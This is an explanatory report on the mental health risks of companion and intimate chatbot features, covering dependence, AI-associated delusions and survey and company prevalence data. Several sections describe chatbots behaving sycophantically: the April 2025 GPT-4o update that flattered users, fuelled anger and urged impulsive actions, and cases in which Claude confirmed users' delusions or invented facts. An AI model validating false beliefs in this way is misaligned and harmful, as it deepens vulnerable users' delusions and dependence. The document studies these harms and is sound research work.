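# Mental health risks of companion and intimate features in AI chatbots

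## Companion chatbots, intimate features and the harms in question

A companion chatbot is a program that people use mainly for a continuing relationship with a friend, confidant or lover, rather than for tasks such as drafting letters. Today's companions run on large language models, which generate text by predicting likely continuations of the text they receive. Early chatbots such as Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA picked out key words and turned them into open-ended questions, which limited how personal an exchange could become. Language models largely removed that limit. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates of 2 to 24 percent for the share of people who use chatbots for companionship and emotional support. Some of those users say they feel happier, or even less suicidal, as a result.

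Other users have been harmed, or say they have. The harms at issue are dependence on the chatbot, delusions and other symptoms of psychosis, and suicide. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles on the subject and separated harms to users from failures in a chatbot's output, such as false information or bad advice in a crisis. Much of the research has examined only the chatbot's replies, but a user may act on a bad reply or ignore it.

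### How a language model comes to act as a companion

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well, then refine it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage. Staff fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then have it respond to prompts, score the responses, and adjust the model to make higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores combine several signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. When people supply the ratings, their preferences influence the model. Dohnány and colleagues point out that people prefer information that confirms what they already believe, so a model can learn to validate users because raters liked validation.

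A companion chatbot also needs a persona. This comes from instructions, placed before the conversation, which give the chatbot a name, a temperament and a relationship to the user. Creating a persona requires no retraining, and a long conversation can have the same effect without written instructions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe how a user can, knowingly or not, move a chatbot from its default role as a polite assistant to a quite different one.

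Memory features store material from earlier chats and feed it back into later ones. *Playing with the dials of belief* (Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) considers this psychiatrically relevant because themes recur and grow from one session to the next instead of starting afresh, while the chatbot's style drifts toward the user's own. Voice adds to the impression of talking to a person. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who specialises in psychosis, lists voice as a possible risk factor, alongside conversations of thousands of messages and the belief that the chatbot is sentient. He bases the list on public reports of harm and adds that having a risk factor does not mean harm will follow.

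Some companies sell companionship through dedicated apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which Dohnány and colleagues describe as designed to substitute for human social interaction. ChatGPT is a general assistant, and people who treat it as a companion have usually made it one through their own instructions and habits, but their attachment can be just as strong. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, users told interviewers that the loss resembled a death, according to a study that Diel and colleagues summarise. A case cited repeatedly in the psychiatric literature is that of a Florida man whose grief over a lost ChatGPT persona ended in a fatal encounter with police. Rules and studies that cover only dedicated apps will therefore miss some companion use.

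Companion features are the design elements that support a companion relationship with the user: a persona, memory across chats, expressed affection, voice and unprompted messages. Memory, for example, lets a chatbot open a conversation by asking about the user's job interview the day before. Intimate features are romantic or sexual companion features, such as erotic role-play, in which user and chatbot write a sexual scene together in character. Because an erotic persona normally comes with memory and affection, it is hard to tell which feature is responsible for any harm.

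### Sycophancy, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user in ways that make its replies less accurate. A warm reply is not necessarily sycophantic, since it can still correct the user.

The best-documented episode began on Thursday 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday the company had decided that the model's behaviour was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each chat. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first public explanation, described the withdrawn model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. On 2 May OpenAI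 added that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and acknowledged that such behaviour raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Together with changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data, this weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. The model did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

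The company called its diagnosis an early assessment, and neither statement included a measure of how much more the model agreed with people or how those people fared. The episode is therefore good evidence about a mechanism and one company's testing, but it provides no evidence of how many users were harmed. Users had liked the update. Dohnány and colleagues use the term "proxy failure" for cases like this, in which developers optimise a convenient stand-in for what people value, here a click of approval, and end up working against users' long-term wellbeing.

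### Delusion, psychosis, mania and dependence

A delusion is a false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Psychosis is a broader loss of contact with reality, which clinicians recognise by delusions, hallucinations (hearing or seeing what is not there) or disorganised thought and speech. Mania is a period, typically a week or more, of abnormally high energy and elevated or irritable mood, severe enough to disrupt a person's life or put them in hospital. Its symptoms include little need for sleep, racing thoughts, inflated self-regard and reckless decisions, and it can occur with or without delusions. Morrin and colleagues know of chatbot users who resembled manic patients but held no clearly delusional belief. In an expansive mood, these users worked with the chatbot on a joint project they saw as hugely important, and neglected food, sleep and other people.

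Someone who stays up two nights over a promising idea but drops it when a colleague finds the error is showing ordinary enthusiasm, not delusion, and probably not mania either. There is a wide range of states between this and psychiatric illness. Psychiatrists use "overvalued beliefs" for strong, emotionally charged convictions that members of a subculture typically share and that need not be psychotic. Morrin and colleagues use "epistemic drift" for gradual shifts in what feels true over months of chatting. They think these shifts are far more common than delusions, although nobody has yet counted either properly. A delusional spiral occurs when a user and a chatbot build up a false belief together over a long exchange.

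Emotional dependence is harder to define, and no diagnostic manual defines it for chatbots. It usually means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that the person finds hard to stop and that crowds out other relationships or activities. Loneliness, the distress of having less company than one wants, may lead someone to a chatbot, but it is not dependence on one. Attachment is not dependence either, because a person can be fond of a chatbot, miss it when it is unavailable, and still keep up friendships and a job.

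Questionnaires often blur these distinctions. Diel and colleagues found that researchers had mostly adapted their scales from ones for smartphone or internet addiction, or had written new ones, without checking them against clinical assessment. Some of the scales don't distinguish needing a chatbot for work from needing it for comfort. One such questionnaire put 76 percent of 1,000 users in the range of light to moderate dependence, but that result probably reflects the design of the scale more than the users' actual dependence. Karthik Sarma, a resident in psychiatry at the University of California, San Francisco, is developing a screening tool with separate questions for the two kinds of dependence. His sample questions on emotional dependence, in UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, include whether a person prefers the chatbot to family or friends, or feels that it understands them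 better than anyone else. He thinks no single answer is necessarily a problem, but a combination may be cause for concern.

### Why "AI psychosis" is not a diagnosis

Journalists and online communities popularised the term "AI psychosis" in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted Ashleigh Golden, a Stanford psychiatry instructor, as saying the term was "not in any clinical diagnostic manual", and researchers who use it still agree. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* (Hudon and Stip, 2025), for instance, uses it as a descriptive label and makes no causal claim.

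James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, told Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, that "psychosis" may be a misnomer for the reported cases, which mainly involve delusions rather than the full set of symptoms. Morrin and colleagues agree and use the term "AI-associated delusions", because hallucinations and disordered thought have been uncommon in the cases collected so far. Augustin and colleagues narrow that term to persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot have elaborated together over a sustained exchange, which excludes misplaced trust in a chatbot's factual claims and general emotional upset.

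Sarma objects to the term "AI psychosis" because it implies that the AI caused the psychosis. He prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which covers any psychosis where chatbot use is linked to the onset, content or worsening of symptoms, and leaves the cause open. One of his patients, who has bipolar disorder, takes many showers when a manic episode is coming on. The showers do not cause the mania, and very long chatbot sessions may likewise be an early symptom of an illness that has already begun.

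### Catalyst, amplifier or object

The most useful attempt to sort the cases is a 2026 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health* by Matthew Flathers, a software engineer, Spencer Roux, who has lived experience of schizophrenia, and John Torous, a psychiatrist. It classifies them by the role the chatbot played.

A chatbot is a catalyst when it sets off new symptoms in a previously healthy person. A possible case is the father whose question about pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and a conviction that he had found formulas that could alter reality. A chatbot is an amplifier when it worsens an existing illness. In Torous's example in the Harvard Gazette, a patient who is managing an established illness well begins a romance with a chatbot, stays up all night with it, sees fewer people and deteriorates. A chatbot is an object when the delusion is about the chatbot itself, as when someone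 in the early stages of schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers. That person would probably go on to develop schizophrenia even if the chatbot disappeared. The paper's fourth role, coauthor, covers chatbots that help to develop a harmful story over time, as happened before a man entered Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 intending to kill the Queen.

In *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out that people with psychosis have always worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Unlike a television, however, a chatbot can reply to the user. Augustin and colleagues suggest, as a working hypothesis, that delusions may be shifting from ones about a technology to ones that people construct with it.

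The catalyst role matters most for the question of harm, and it is the hardest to establish. Torous defines it in two ways, either that the person has no history of psychotic illness or that the person was not likely to develop it. Someone with an undetected genetic risk meets the first definition but not the second, and press accounts seldom include a family history. Sarma raises a further possibility that fits neither role neatly, in which a person who would have had an episode anyway has it sooner or more severely because of the chatbot. Torous considers true catalyst cases very rare, and hospital records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee are consistent with that view. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) reports that researchers there found 28 patients whose symptoms chatbot use appeared to have worsened, and classed 18 under amplifier and 3 under catalyst. These numbers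 are so small that the proportions could easily shift.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Few sources have the data to show both how common a harm is and whether chatbots cause it. Researchers need counts of the people affected and of the group they came from to measure how common a harm is, and some idea of what would have happened without the chatbot to show that it was the cause.

| Kind of evidence | On frequency | On cause |
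|---|---|---|
| Press reports, lawsuits, single case reports | Such cases occur; no rate | A plausible sequence of events, often without the medical history |
| Chat logs | Little, since the users are few and selected | What each side wrote, and in what order; not whether the user would have fallen ill anyway |
| Simulated conversations | How often a model fails on chosen prompts | Whether a model can reinforce a false belief in text; nothing about human reactions |
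| Surveys and correlational studies | How many respondents report an experience, subject to sampling and to the scale | Which things go together; a one-off survey cannot show which came first |
| Company data | Signs of distress among very many real users, by the company's own measures | Very little without comparable non-users |
| Patient records | A rate among people in care; misses those outside it and chatbot use that nobody wrote down | A clinician's judgement about timing and role |
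| Randomised trials | Little about rare outcomes | The strongest evidence, but only on whatever the researchers assigned |

Clinicians' impressions are also inconclusive. Torous expected a wave of patients after reading the news, but it never came. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, noticed more people arriving with AI-related delusions and therefore searched the records of 215,712 patients, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

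Single cases can look more conclusive than they are. Augustin and colleagues summarise the first published clinical case of new-onset AI-associated psychosis, in which the patient relapsed after going back to the chatbot. The patient had also stopped taking antipsychotic medication, which could also explain the relapse.

Most of the 36 articles on dependence that Diel and colleagues reviewed collected data at a single point in time, so a link between dependence and depression could run either way. One study followed 3,843 adolescents across two time points and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. Whether adults follow the same pattern is unknown. At the time of the review, there was even less research on psychosis. Six of the seven articles were conceptual, and the other tested chatbots on simulated users.

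Trials avoid the problem of which way causation runs, but they are poorly suited to studying psychosis. Researchers cannot ethically try to induce it, and it is too rare to turn up by chance. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants, the size of one in the Diel review, would contain about 0.1 cases on average. A trial of that size can detect changes in loneliness or dependence, but it could miss psychosis altogether even if chatbots sometimes cause it.

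## How many people use chatbots for companionship, romance or sex

Two careful US surveys differ by a factor of four on how many adults use AI for companionship. In July 2025, 16 percent said they had used AI for companionship, and in February 2026, 4 percent said they use chatbots for it. With roughly 270 million adults in the country, those shares equal about 43 million and 11 million people. A harm that affects one companion user in 10,000 would therefore affect about 4,300 people by the first estimate and about 1,100 by the second.

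### Companionship among adults

The 16 percent comes from AP-NORC's *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (2025), a poll of 1,437 US adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. NORC recruits its panel by random sampling, which makes its results more trustworthy than those from a poll of volunteers. Companionship was the least common of the eight uses the poll asked about. Among adults under 30, about a quarter used AI for companionship, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Here's how Americans say they're using AI, according to poll*.

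The 4 percent comes from the Pew Research Center, which also recruits its panel at random. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 49 percent said yes. They asked only these users about specific purposes. Eight percent of the users said they ever use chatbots "for companionship" and 20 percent "for emotional support or advice", which is equivalent to 4 and 10 percent of all adults. Men and women were equally likely to report using chatbots for companionship, while women were slightly more likely to report using them for emotional support or advice. One in five adults under 30 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice, compared with about one in ten aged 30 to 49.

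Sampling error cannot explain a gap of 12 points, since the margins are 3.6 points for AP-NORC and 1.6 for Pew. Growth in use cannot explain it either, because the lower figure is newer and the share of adults using ChatGPT rose from 34 to 44 percent between Pew's 2025 and 2026 surveys. The most likely explanation is the wording. "Ever used" includes people who tried it once, whereas "do you ever use" suggests current use. AP-NORC also asked about AI in general, which some people may take to include voice assistants. Its list had no entry for emotional support, so someone who had talked to ChatGPT about a divorce could only record it under companionship. When Pew offered both options, more than twice as many people chose emotional support as companionship.

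A third US survey used a much wider definition. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) classes 27 percent of 4,268 adult internet users, interviewed by the polling firm YouGov in May 2026, as "AI companion users". According to Elon University's summary report of the same title (2026), people qualified if they had used AI for any one of seven purposes in the past six months. These include romantic chat and companionship when lonely, but someone who had used AI only for amusement would also count. Among the companion users, 66 percent had used it for amusement.

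The detailed tables allow a stricter count. Of these companion users, 20 percent had used AI for company when lonely, 17 percent described it as somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 19 percent had given their chatbot a name. Each share equals about 5 percent of online adults, close to Pew's 4 percent. Answers still depended heavily on wording, even within one questionnaire. When Rainie and Husser asked the same people directly whether they consider AI a friend, 31 percent said yes, nearly twice the 17 percent who had picked "friend or confidante" from three descriptions.

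The best current estimate is that 4 to 5 percent of US adults use chatbots for companionship in a fairly strict sense. The 16 percent figure is better read as the share who have ever tried something similar. Even Pew's figure should be read with some caution, because only about 3 percent of the people it originally approached answered, after refusals at every stage. Weighting corrects for differences in age or education between those people and everyone else, but it may not correct for differences in loneliness or how much they like technology.

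British surveys have mostly asked about emotional use as a whole. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) surveyed 2,028 people in a sample built to match the census. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says 33 percent had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8 percent weekly and 4 percent daily. GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* gives another figure from the same survey: 5 percent used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. AISI broke down products only for people who reported some emotional use, so the 5 percent is probably a share of that third, which would be less than 2 percent of everyone surveyed.

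*Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts of the Oxford Internet Institute, found that 31 percent of regular users, meaning people who use a language model at least weekly, turn to one for personal and emotional support. This does not confirm AISI's 33 percent, because the two figures cover different groups. The Oxford study's examples of support also include asking for help with decisions, which need not be emotional. A quarter of these regular users said they have a meaningful conversation with a model at least occasionally.

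### Romantic and sexual use

Neither Pew nor AP-NORC asked about romance or sex. The figures for adults on these uses come from Rainie and Husser, who asked about romantic chat in the past six months and, in a later question, whether people ever use AI for "sexual chat or roleplay". The percentages below are shares of the 1,000 companion users, not of all adults.

| | All | Men | Women | Aged 18–44 | Aged 45 and over |
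|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic chat, past six months | 9% | 11% | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Sexual chat or role-play | 9% | 11% | 5% | 11% | 4% |

Nine percent of 27 percent is about 2.4 percent of online adults for each activity. Nobody has published how far the two groups overlap, so the share who do at least one could be anywhere from 2.4 percent, if the groups are identical, to nearly 5 percent, if nobody does both.

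The differences by sex and age are wider among all online adults than among companion users, because men and younger people are also more likely to be companion users. Thirty percent of online men and 24 percent of online women qualified as companion users. Multiplying these shares by the rates of romantic and sexual chat among companion users gives about 3.3 percent of online men for each activity, compared with 1.4 percent of online women for romantic chat and 1.2 percent for sexual chat. The estimates by age are rougher because the published age bands do not line up, but they are around 4 percent for those under 45 and around 1 percent for those older.

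These estimates rest on few people. About 90 of the 1,000 respondents reported romantic chat and about 90 sexual chat, and only 20 to 30 in each group were women. The survey's general margin of error implies a range of roughly 2 to 3 percent of online adults for either activity, but that assumes a random sample. YouGov instead matched and weighted members of online panels to census data, and people who volunteer for online surveys may well use chatbots more than others do. Careless answers could also inflate estimates of such rare behaviour. If one respondent in 100 ticked the box by mistake, that could account for a large part of a 2.4 percent estimate. Embarrassment would lower the estimates, because some people would not report these chats.

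A comparison with Pew's data gives some reassurance that the sample doesn't overstate use. Eight percent of the companion users, or about 2.2 percent of online adults, had used Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. In Pew's survey, Gottfried and colleagues found a higher rate, 3 percent of all adults. So a few percent of adults is a reasonable estimate for romantic or sexual use, and the higher rate among men is probably real. The data are too sparse for finer estimates, such as how common sexual use is among women over 45. They also don't distinguish people who tried an erotic scene once out of curiosity from people who have a nightly relationship with a chatbot.

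### Teenagers

Surveys of adults leave out minors, who also use products meant for adults. The companion app Nomi, for example, requires users to be 18, but Robb, of the US children's media charity Common Sense Media, says this rule is not effectively enforced.

The most quoted figure for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media's *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), a nationally representative survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17. It found that 72 percent had used an AI companion at least once and 52 percent were regular users, meaning they used one a few times a month or more. *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*, from the California School Boards Association, shows that 13 percent of those surveyed used companions daily and 21 percent a few times a week, which leaves 18 percent who used them a few times a month.

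The survey excluded homework helpers and voice assistants that only answer questions, but counted ChatGPT or Claude if teenagers used it as a companion, so each teenager had to decide what a companion is. Narrower questions produce much lower figures. *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 16 percent of US teenagers said they use AI for casual conversation and 12 percent for emotional support or advice. The 52 percent therefore probably includes many teenagers who play with characters in ways that few people would call a relationship.

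Newer data do not show whether that share has changed. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) covers 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 and reports what they do with AI rather than whether they use companions. Of those who use AI, 37 percent had discussed feelings or personal problems with it, and 13 percent did so at least weekly. Because 86 percent of the children use AI, the weekly figure is about 11 percent of the whole age group.

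### What the companies count

Company usage data avoids the faulty memory and embarrassment that can distort survey answers, but it usually counts conversations or accounts, not people. Anthropic has estimated that 2.9 percent of conversations with its chatbot Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support, advice and companionship, so the share for companionship alone must be smaller. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2.9 percent estimate beside the 16 percent from AP-NORC.

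Claude's conversations are also a poor guide to how people use chatbots in general. Gottfried and colleagues report that 6 percent of US adults use Claude, while 44 percent use ChatGPT. Among the companion users in the Elon survey, only 3 percent named Claude as the chatbot they use most, while 54 percent named ChatGPT. If people who want a companion mostly use other chatbots, Claude's conversations will contain less companionship than the average chatbot's.

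Dedicated apps publish totals that look far larger. Replika reported more than 40 million users in 2025, as Moore and colleagues note. Such totals may include people who tried the app once and never returned, and they do not show how many people still use it, how often, or in which countries. They also do not measure companion use overall, most of which seems to take place on general assistants. In the Elon survey, 1 percent of companion users named Character.AI as their main chatbot.

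### Why the figures differ so much

The main figures are easier to compare with their denominators beside them.

| Source | Share of whom or what | What counts, and over what period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults | AI for companionship, ever | 16% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Chatbots for companionship, "do you ever use" | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Chatbots for emotional support or advice, "do you ever use" | 10% |
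| Elon University | US adults online | Any of seven purposes, including entertainment, past six months | 27% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adults online | Romantic chat, past six months | about 2.4% |
| AISI | UK survey participants | Companionship, emotional support or social interaction | 33% in the past year, 8% weekly, 4% daily |
| Enock and Margetts | UK weekly users of language models | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
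| Common Sense Media | US teenagers aged 13–17 | AI companions, a few times a month or more | 52% |
| Anthropic, cited by Moore and colleagues | Conversations with Claude | Emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% |

The period a survey question covers can change the result eightfold. In the AISI survey, 33 percent of respondents had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4 percent did so daily. The choice of activity matters nearly as much. Emotional support is two and a half times as common as companionship in Pew's data, and Elon's broad category is five times as large as its item on company when lonely. Reporting a share of chatbot users instead of all adults roughly doubles a US figure, because about half of US adults use chatbots. Two or three such choices together can produce a tenfold difference between compatible surveys. They also help to explain the range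 of 2 to 24 percent that Dohnány and colleagues give for companionship and emotional support.

### How 3 percent of conversations can fit with 16 percent of people

The share of people who use a chatbot for companionship can be much larger than the share of conversations about companionship, without the two figures conflicting. In an invented example, 100 people have 5,000 conversations with a chatbot in a year, an average of 50 each, and 16 of them sometimes use it for companionship. If 3 percent of the conversations are about companionship, that makes 150, or about nine for each of the 16 people. If those people also have 50 conversations each, their other 41 or so are about things like recipes and spreadsheets.

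If the 16% of people who use the chatbot for companionship chat about as often as everyone else, they need to spend only about 19% of their conversations on it for companionship to make up about 3% of all conversations (0.16 × 0.19 ≈ 0.03). If they chat twice as often as average, about 9% is enough.

AP-NORC's 16 percent is a share of all adults, including those who have never used AI. At least 60 percent of adults had used AI, since that many had searched for information with it, so 16 percent of adults is at most 27 percent of users. With 27 people in the example instead of 16, each would need only five or six companionship conversations a year. But AP-NORC asked whether people had ever used AI for companionship, so some of the 27 would have stopped before the year began, and the rest would each need more conversations.

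The same totals of 150 companionship conversations and 16 people can also come from very different patterns of use. All 16 people might have about nine conversations each, or 14 might have two each and the other two 61 each. In the second case, two people account for about four-fifths of the companionship conversations. The difference matters to someone worried about dependence, but neither the survey figure nor the company figure shows which pattern is closer to the truth.

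Counting messages instead of conversations changes the result again. If an ordinary conversation has 10 messages and a companionship conversation has 40, the 150 companionship conversations contain 6,000 of the 54,500 messages, or 11 percent. A company could truthfully report companionship use as either 3 percent of conversations or 11 percent of messages.

### Heavy users

Surveys usually record how many days people use a chatbot but not how long they spend on it, so they only partly capture heavy use. If daily use counts as heavy, 4 percent of AISI's UK sample are heavy users of AI for emotional purposes, or about one in eight of those who used it that way in the past year. Among US teenagers, 13 percent use AI companions daily, or between one in five and one in six of those who have ever tried one.

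US figures for adults mostly cover chatbot use of every kind. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4 percent of adults use chatbots "almost constantly", but these are not necessarily the 4 percent who use them for companionship, and many may be using them at work. In the Elon tables, 36 percent of companion users use chatbots daily for any purpose. Romantic chat was more common among daily users, at 13 percent, than among people who use chatbots a few times a year, at 2 percent. By calculation from those tables, just over half of the people who reported romantic chat were daily chatbot users, as were a little under half of those who reported sexual chat. Romantic users are thus heavier chatbot users than average, although the survey does not show how much of that time they spend on romantic chat.

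AISI's frequencies also allow a rough estimate of how much emotional use comes from daily users. If daily users chat on 365 days a year, weekly users on 52, and everyone else who reported some use on six, the 4 percent who chat daily account for between 73 and 80 percent of days of emotional use, depending on whether the 8 percent of weekly users includes them. The six days are a guess, but with twelve, daily users would still account for about two-thirds or more. Their share of messages would be higher than their share of days if they also have longer conversations.

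The heaviest users include people like the 19 whose chat logs Moore and colleagues collected because the users or their families reported psychological harm. The logs contain 391,562 messages from users and chatbots together, an average of more than 20,000 per person. Because the researchers sought out harmed users, the logs can't be used to estimate how common such heavy use is. But a few heavy users can account for a large share of a message count. A log of average length in this group contains as many messages as 2,000 people having one ten-message chat each.

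## How often signs of psychosis and dependence appear in company data and patient records

OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center found psychosis linked to chatbot use in 0.013 percent of psychiatric patients over more than three years. The rate among patients is lower even though many of them are already seriously ill and the researchers had years of notes to search. The main reason is that the researchers counted only psychosis linked to chatbot use, while OpenAI counted any possible signs of psychosis or mania.

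### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07 percent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's chief executive, as cited in Raicu's *About chatbot psychosis*. From that figure, The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* estimates that 560,000 people a week (0.07 percent) show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 1.2 million show suicidal signs, and 1.2 million show signs of attachment. With 900 million weekly users, 0.07 percent would be 630,000 people. Because the three groups overlap, the total at 800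 million users could be anywhere between 1.2 million and just under 3 million people.

To produce the estimates, OpenAI first wrote detailed guides describing each kind of sensitive conversation and asked outside clinicians to review its definitions. The guide for psychosis and mania also covers milder signals, such as an isolated delusion. The guide for emotional reliance separates healthy use from an exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, obligations or wellbeing, which is close to what clinicians would call emotional dependence. OpenAI then estimated how often such conversations occur in ChatGPT traffic. It called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might change substantially as its definitions, methods and users changed, so a higher figure later, such as 0.10 percent, would not by itself show that more users had become ill.

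The company also gave its estimates as shares of messages: 0.01 percent for psychosis or mania and 0.03 percent for attachment. If people with signs of psychosis or mania write as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages contains such a sign. If they write five times as many, which is plausible for someone in a manic state, the share is about one in 35. Either way, most of their messages contain no such sign. The same calculation doesn't work for suicide, because the message figure of 0.05 percent includes implicit signs and the user figure does not.

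Pew found that 8 percent of US chatbot users use chatbots for companionship. If the same were true of ChatGPT's users worldwide, and if the 0.15 percent who show signs of heightened attachment in a given week were all companion users, then about one companion user in 50 would show such signs each week. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, people can become attached to a chatbot that they think of as a work tool. Still, the calculation suggests that dependence may be much more common among companion users than among ChatGPT's users overall.

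These figures don't show how ChatGPT replied. OpenAI reported separately that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, had cut the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide and by about 80 percent in those showing emotional reliance. But it gave no starting rates for real traffic, so readers can't calculate how many bad replies remained. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, the new version met the company's standards 92 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for the previous version.

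### Why rare signs are hard to count

Suppose that a million people use a chatbot in a week and that 700 of them, or 0.07 percent, show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector catches 90 percent of these people, which is 630. It wrongly flags just 0.1 percent of the other 999,300, but that is still 999 people. In total it flags 1,629 people, 61 percent of them wrongly. The company would report a rate of 0.16 percent, more than double the true one.

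OpenAI describes the same problem in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The company has to balance precision, the share of flagged conversations that are of concern, against recall, the share of concerning conversations that the system flags. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more concerning conversations. OpenAI said it had to accept some false positives to get useful recall, but it published no figure for either measure.

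Those values matter a great deal for a number as small as 0.07 percent. If *F* is the share of users flagged, *s* the share of true cases that the detector catches and *f* the share of healthy users that it flags by mistake, the true rate *p* follows from

*p* = (*F* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

If *F* is 0.07 percent and the detector catches 90 percent of cases but wrongly flags 0.05 percent of healthy users, the true rate is about 0.02 percent. If it catches only half of cases and wrongly flags 0.01 percent of healthy users, the true rate is about 0.12 percent. Among 800 million users, those rates amount to about 180,000 and 960,000 people. A company can correct for such errors by having staff check a sample of conversations by hand, but OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected the 0.07 percent figure.

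Text also gives only limited evidence of a person's mental health. A novelist writing a paranoid character, or a woman describing her brother's symptoms, may write much the same things as someone who is ill, while a person who hides a delusion well may write nothing unusual. Nobody examined the users, and OpenAI accordingly refers to "possible signs".

OpenAI also did not compare ChatGPT users with similar people who don't use it. If one adult in 300 has schizophrenia, 800 million users would include about 2.7 million people with it, and some of them would mention their symptoms to a chatbot whether or not it affected them. The estimate of 560,000 therefore includes people who were ill before they used ChatGPT, and it does not show how many became ill or got worse because of it.

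### Anthropic's study of distorted beliefs

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 to estimate how often Claude might lead a user into false beliefs. A small model first filtered out conversations where the problem hardly arises, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest, from none to severe, for their potential to distort the user's view of reality.

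Opus rated this potential as severe in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048 percent, or about 720 conversations, it also found signs that a user had adopted a false belief or acted on one. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns*, a summary of the study, describes users who ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. The researchers consider 0.048 percent a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to tell Claude. But some of the signs are weak, such as "You've opened my eyes", which a user could also say after a good explanation.

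The severe category covers more than delusions. It includes conversations where Claude confirmed a delusion, such as belief in a government plot, and ones where it supplied invented information. For example, confirming without caveats that a user has a rare disease, based on vague symptoms, would count as severe, even though a user who believed it would be misinformed rather than psychotic.

The study also measured attachment and dependence. Severe attachment, where the user's identity seemed bound up with Claude, appeared in one conversation in 1,200. Severe dependence, where the user seemed unable to get through the day without Claude, appeared in one in 2,500. Sharma and colleagues treat both as conditions that may make users easier to mislead, and conversations with more severe attachment or dependence generally had more potential for distortion.

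The researchers compared Opus's ratings with human ones, and more than 95 percent were within one level of the human rating. That is good agreement for most purposes, but it leaves a lot of room for error in the rarest category, severe. Opus rated one conversation in 245 as having moderate potential to distort reality, about five times as many as it rated severe. If it had wrongly raised a tenth of the truly moderate conversations to severe, they would make up more than half of the severe ratings. The initial filter lowers the counts, because it missed a little over a tenth of the conversations the study was meant to find.

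Coding makes up about 40 percent of Claude's conversations and lowers the overall rate. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for Claude to replace users' moral judgements or take over their personal decisions. When they combined all three kinds of potential and counted moderate as well as severe ratings, the rate was about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent in those about software. A product that people use mainly for companionship could therefore have a far higher rate than Claude's average, even with the same model.

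In the severe cases of distorted reality, Claude usually agreed with something the user already believed. Some users suspected relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were stalking them, and Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof. Others believed they were prophets or divine beings. These conversations tended to escalate over dozens of exchanges as users asked for confirmation, got it, and built on it.

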